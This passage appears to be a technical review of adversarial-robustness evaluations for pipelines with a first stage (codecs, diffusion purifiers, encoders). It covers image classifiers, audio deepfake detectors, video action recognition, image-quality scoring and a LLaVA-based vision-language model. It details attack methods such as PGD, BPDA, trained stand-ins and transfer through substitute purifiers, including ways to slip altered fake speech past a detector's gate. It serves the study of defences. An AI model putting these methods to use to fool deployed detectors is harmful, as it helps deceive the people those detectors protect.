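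Their main interest was realism, which depends on how closely a codec's reconstructions, taken as a group, resemble natural photographs. Distortion is the average difference between each picture and its reconstruction, and making a codec more realistic can increase it. For example, if compression has erased the texture of a tree's leaves, a realistic codec invents plausible leaves, even though they differ from the real ones.

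The codec CRDR has an adjustable realism setting, so a tester can vary the realism without changing the network. The table gives robust accuracy on 5,000 images for an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier placed after CRDR.

| PGD steps | Low realism, ε = 4/255 | High realism, ε = 4/255 | Low realism, ε = 8/255 | High realism, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
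| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

High realism helped in every row, partly because accuracy on unaltered images was 62.02% with high realism and 46.14% with low. The high-realism version also kept a larger share of that accuracy, 31% against 17% after 400 steps at ε = 4/255. Realism is less useful for comparing codecs of different designs. At ε = 4/255, ELIC, which was built for low distortion, kept 16.43%, while HiFiC, which was built for realism, kept 11.83%.

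This is the strongest evidence so far that a first stage can help. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on all 500 of their test images with only ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. CRDR had no randomness to obstruct the attack, the attacker had its full gradients, and doubling the attack from 200 to 400 steps lowered the high-realism figure by less than a point.

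The benefit is still modest. Most of the experiments by Räber and colleagues used ten attack steps, including a comparison in which CRDR scored 35.88% and an adversarially trained network scored 33.20%. After 400 steps, CRDR scores far below that network's published figure. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models that were already robust. Each model's accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255 was at least 58% without CRDR and fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points with it.

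### Can gradient masking explain the benefit?

End-to-end attacks can fail badly, as the same study found with another codec, Hyperprior, a learned codec built for low distortion. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 under four attacks. In the last column, the attacker trained a small network on the codec's inputs and outputs and used that network's gradient in place of the codec's.

| Codec | No attack | Classifier-only | Gradient through the codec | BPDA with the identity | Trained stand-in |
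|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior's gradient was useless to the end-to-end attack, which did no worse when Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers. A tester who ran only that attack would have concluded that Hyperprior was almost perfectly robust.

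They give three reasons to think CRDR is different. Accuracy behind CRDR approaches zero as ε grows, reaching 1.30% at ε = 16/255 with high realism. Attacks using the codec's own gradient also work better than those using BPDA or the trained stand-in at ε = 4/255. Finally, they plot how the loss varies around attacked images and find it no more jagged with high realism (standard deviation 0.3156) than with low (0.3343).

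These arguments make it unlikely that masking explains the difference between the two realism settings, but they do not rule it out. The loss was about six times as jagged with either version of CRDR in front of the classifier as it was for the classifier alone, where the standard deviation was 0.0544. An attack that succeeds at a large ε can also miss adversarial examples at a small one.

A difference in step counts explains one apparent sign of masking more simply. At ε = 16/255, high-realism CRDR had 7.98% accuracy under the stand-in attack and 13.93% under PGD with the true gradient. Räber and colleagues take this to mean that the true gradient becomes less effective on such unusual inputs. But they list 100 steps for the stand-in attack and ten for PGD, and with 100 steps the true gradient reduced accuracy to 2.54%.

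Attacks on the high-realism version of CRDR at ε = 8/255 provide another, stronger sign. An attack that used gradients from a medium-realism version reduced accuracy to 21.18%, while one that used the high-realism version's own gradients reduced it only to 24.32%.

Repeated compression is a clear case of masking. The same four researchers had earlier reported that compressing a picture many times strengthened the defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.92% when the gradient passed through all 50 rounds and 7.10% when it passed through just one. The effect was milder with repeated CRDR, where Räber and colleagues accept that some masking remains. They rule out masking more firmly in their abstract than their experiments support, and the 19.22% may fall further under a better attack.

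### Fake speech and a gated purifier

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) describes a defense for detectors that label speech as genuine or computer-generated. The attacker slightly alters a fake recording so that the detector accepts it as genuine. Strong purification can remove the alteration, but also the faint traces of synthesis that the detector relies on.

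Their system therefore purifies each recording v lightly at first and compares the detector's "genuine" score s before and after:

gap = s(v) − s(lightly purified v).

If the gap exceeds a threshold set using ordinary recordings, the system purifies the recording strongly and scores the result. Otherwise it scores the original. An attacker who keeps the gap small can avoid purification.

The adaptive attack ran the whole system forwards, including the gate's decision, but used BPDA with the identity function on the backward pass. It took 20 PGD steps, averaged gradients over eight runs, and changed the waveform by at most 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1. Kayhan and Yan tested 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings and measured the equal error rate, where a lower value means better detection. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake recordings accepted equals the share of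 genuine recordings rejected.

| Defence | Equal error rate, AASIST detector | Equal error rate, RawGAT-ST detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.17% | 23.33% |
| Coarser rounding of the waveform | 16.67% | 20.00% |
| Purifying every recording | 26.67% | 14.17% |
| Gated purification | 25.00% | 13.33% |

Against an attacker who ignored the defence, the gated system's error rate was about 4% on both detectors. The adaptive attack raised it to 25.00% and 13.33%, mostly by getting past the gate. The gate had flagged 93% to 94% of altered recordings in the earlier tests but flagged only about a third in this one, so the rest reached the detector unpurified. Under this attack, the gated system made two fewer errors in 120 recordings than a system that purified everything on one detector, and one fewer on the other. It also did less harm to unaltered recordings.

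Even these figures probably overstate the system's robustness. Du and colleagues' tests showed that BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers for images. The attack's loss also contained only the final score, and the gate is a hard switch with no useful derivative, so the attacker could not use the gradient to keep the gap small. Adding the gap to the loss would be an obvious improvement, since the gate is a kind of detector, like those that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. Kayhan and Yan themselves warn that more steps or more averaging could increase the damage.

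### Video recognition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (*VideoPure*, 2025) use a video diffusion model to purify the input to a network that recognises human actions. They tested it at ε = 4/255 on about 100 videos from each of two collections. Some of the attacks included the purifier when computing gradients, mostly using BPDA but also using the gradient method from DiffAttack. Besides PGD, they ran a temporal attack, which combines gradients from several reorderings of a video's frames. The table gives accuracy for two recognition networks, NL and SlowFast.

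| Videos and network | No attack | PGD, classifier-only | PGD, BPDA | PGD, DiffAttack | Temporal, classifier-only | Temporal, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, NL | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 89.1% | 55.4% | 80.2% |
| UCF-101, SlowFast | 98% | 75.2% | 90.1% | 63.4% | 68.3% | 85.1% |
| Kinetics-400, NL | 91% | 90% | 98% | 81% | 61% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 93% | 82% | 91% | 71% | 66% | 82% |

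The BPDA attacks in the table appear to have been broken, although Jiang and colleagues present the high accuracy under them as evidence of robustness. In the first row, the network classified every attacked video correctly but misclassified some unaltered ones. Including the purifier through BPDA made both attacks weaker in every row, and in three rows the strongest attack was one that ignored the purifier. Raising ε from 4/255 to 16/255 left accuracy under PGD with BPDA at 100%, while accuracy under classifier-only PGD fell to 73.3%. These results show two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

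One step in VideoPure deliberately pushes the purified video away from its input, which breaks the assumption behind BPDA with the identity. Jiang and colleagues say they want to make the attacker's search harder. When they added this step to a simpler version of the purifier, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 99.0% under PGD with BPDA, the only test that relied on the identity assumption. Accuracy fell in every other test, from 97.0% to 89.1% on unaltered videos and from 94.1% to 85.1% under classifier-only PGD.

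Jiang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with BPDA on 30 videos, and 73.3% were still classified correctly, but that attack relied on the same misleading gradient. The first row therefore supports a robust accuracy of at most 55.4%, not the 85.9% average across attacks that they report for that setting. VideoPure uses few denoising steps and no random noise, so an exact-gradient attack with checkpointing should be feasible.

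### Scoring image quality

The final stage of a pipeline can output a score instead of a class. BiRQA (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) compares a degraded picture with the original and estimates how good it looks. The attacker alters the degraded picture to raise its score, and the defence is adversarial training. Under white-box attacks on KADID-10k, a standard test collection, this defence raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and human ratings from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84, where 1 would mean the same order. The defence does not include a purifier, so the results cannot show whether a generator in front of the model would help.

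BiRQA's first stage uses fixed formulas to turn the two images into four maps, which the network takes as input. One map uses zeros and ones to record how each pixel compares with its neighbours. Because these values change in discrete steps, a gradient attack must either use a differentiable approximation of the map or omit its contribution to the gradient.

Gushchin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the scoring error, equal to 0.45 on a ten-point scale in their example. The bound assumes that attacked images are still ranked almost correctly against a set of unattacked ones. A stronger attack could break that assumption, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness to attacks that were not used in training.

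### Questions about pictures

In a vision-language model, an encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts these into a form that a language model can use. Wang and colleagues attacked such a system, built on the language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, as it answered questions about pictures. They used fixed-step PGD with 100 steps at ε = 4/255. The gradient started from the loss on the correct answer and passed through the language model, the projector and the encoder:

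L = −Σ_r log P( a_r | a_1, …, a_(r−1), picture, question ),

where a_r is the r-th word or word fragment of the answer.

They compared the ordinary CLIP encoder with three adversarially trained ones and kept the other two stages the same. Every system had answered all the test questions correctly before the attack, and the table gives the percentage each got wrong afterward. Each row is the encoder in the system being tested, and each column is the encoder used to compute the attack.

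| Encoder in the attacked system | Attack from CLIP | Attack from FARE | Attack from TeCoA | Attack from SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ordinary) | 35.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| FARE (robust) | 0.0% | 13.8% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| TeCoA (robust) | 0.6% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| SimCLIP (robust) | 0.0% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The robust encoders clearly helped against this attack. But the attack succeeded only 35.0% of the time against an undefended encoder, which is surprisingly low given that the same limit was enough to fool an undefended classifier every time. The loss may be part of the reason. It lowers the probability of each word in one particular answer, but the model may still give that answer or an acceptable alternative. A better loss could raise every figure on the diagonal.

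An attacker could also target the encoder alone, changing the picture to push its encoding as far as possible from the original encoding. The encoder comes first, so it receives exactly the picture that the attacker optimised, whereas in a classifier-only attack on a purifier, the purifier changes the picture before the classifier receives it. The attack may still fail if the encoding moves in a direction that does not affect the language model's output. But the attacker does not need to know the question or the language model, and can try the same picture on any system with that encoder.

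### Attackers who lack the first stage

The same table shows that sharing later stages is not enough for an attack to transfer. All four systems had the same projector and language model, yet attacks computed with CLIP almost never worked on the robust encoders. Attacks computed with one robust encoder were 43% to 91% as successful on another as a direct attack.

Wang and colleagues found that attacks transfer much better between purifiers. They assumed that the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier, and cannot query the target. The attacker builds a substitute pipeline from the known classifier and a public diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, attacks it end to end, and sends the resulting image to the target. They used 40 PGD steps at ε = 4/255 and averaged gradients over five runs. The table gives attack success rates, so higher figures mean weaker defences.

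| Target purifier | Classifier-only | BPDA through the substitute | Gradient through the substitute | Gradient through a blur filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% | 39.4% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% | 54.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% | 7.8% |

An attacker who ignores the first stage loses most of the possible success, but using a rough substitute for that stage recovers much of it. Across all eight purifiers, success averaged about 16% for the classifier-only attack and 79% for the attack through the substitute. Some of these errors were not due to the attack, since the purifiers alone caused errors on about 7% of unaltered pictures. The BPDA column adds to the doubts about the audio and video tests, because BPDA achieved only a quarter of the success of an attack using a proper gradient against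 DiffPure.

Wang and colleagues conclude that one broken purifier may expose the whole family, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because the attacker always had an exact copy of the classifier. Without purifiers, PGD images computed on one ordinary classifier fooled classifiers of other designs only 2.8% of the time at the same ε. A defender who keeps the classifier private may therefore be much safer than the table suggests, but the study never varied the purifier and the classifier together.

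Their explanation for the transfer is also less well supported than the success rates. They added random noise to pictures, mapped where each purifier's output remained sensitive to it, and found that the maps were similar. But the similarity score counts agreement on smoothed areas as much as agreement on sensitive ones, so two purifiers that smooth nearly everything would score highly even if their few sensitive pixels were in different places.

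An attacker who can run the first stage but cannot compute its gradient can use the stand-in that Räber and colleagues trained on the stage's inputs and outputs. For JPEG, attacking through the stand-in cut accuracy to 5.19%, compared with 65.68% when the attacker ignored the compression. The method failed on a diffusion purifier, where accuracy was 68.0% before the attack and 69.0% after it, despite about 2,000 GPU-hours of computation. Räber and colleagues suspect that the stand-in could not reproduce the purifier's large random variation. Wang and colleagues' stand-in may have done better because it was a real diffusion model.

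### From laboratory tests to deployed systems

All these experiments used research models and public data, and none attacked a live service. A deployed system usually has more stages than the laboratory version. For example, a website may resize and recompress an uploaded picture, and a telephone line distorts a voice. Kayhan and Yan altered the digital waveform directly and left attacks played through a loudspeaker to future work. Extra stages can weaken an attack that was computed without them, but the JPEG results show that they give little protection once the attacker includes them in the computation.

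White-box tests also give the attacker more knowledge than most real attackers have, so a successful attack is weak evidence of how often a service will be fooled in practice. It is much better evidence about a design built from public parts, because an attacker can download the same encoder, codec or purifier and practise on it. Real attackers also don't have to keep their changes within ε. Someone with a fake recording wants it to pass the detector and sound convincing, and can change samples by more than 0.005 to achieve that.

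Jiang and colleagues limited AutoAttack to 30 videos because a single APGD run took 10.3 hours on one video. Such long runs are a serious obstacle to measuring robust accuracy over a whole test set, but less of an obstacle to an attacker, who may need to succeed on only one video.
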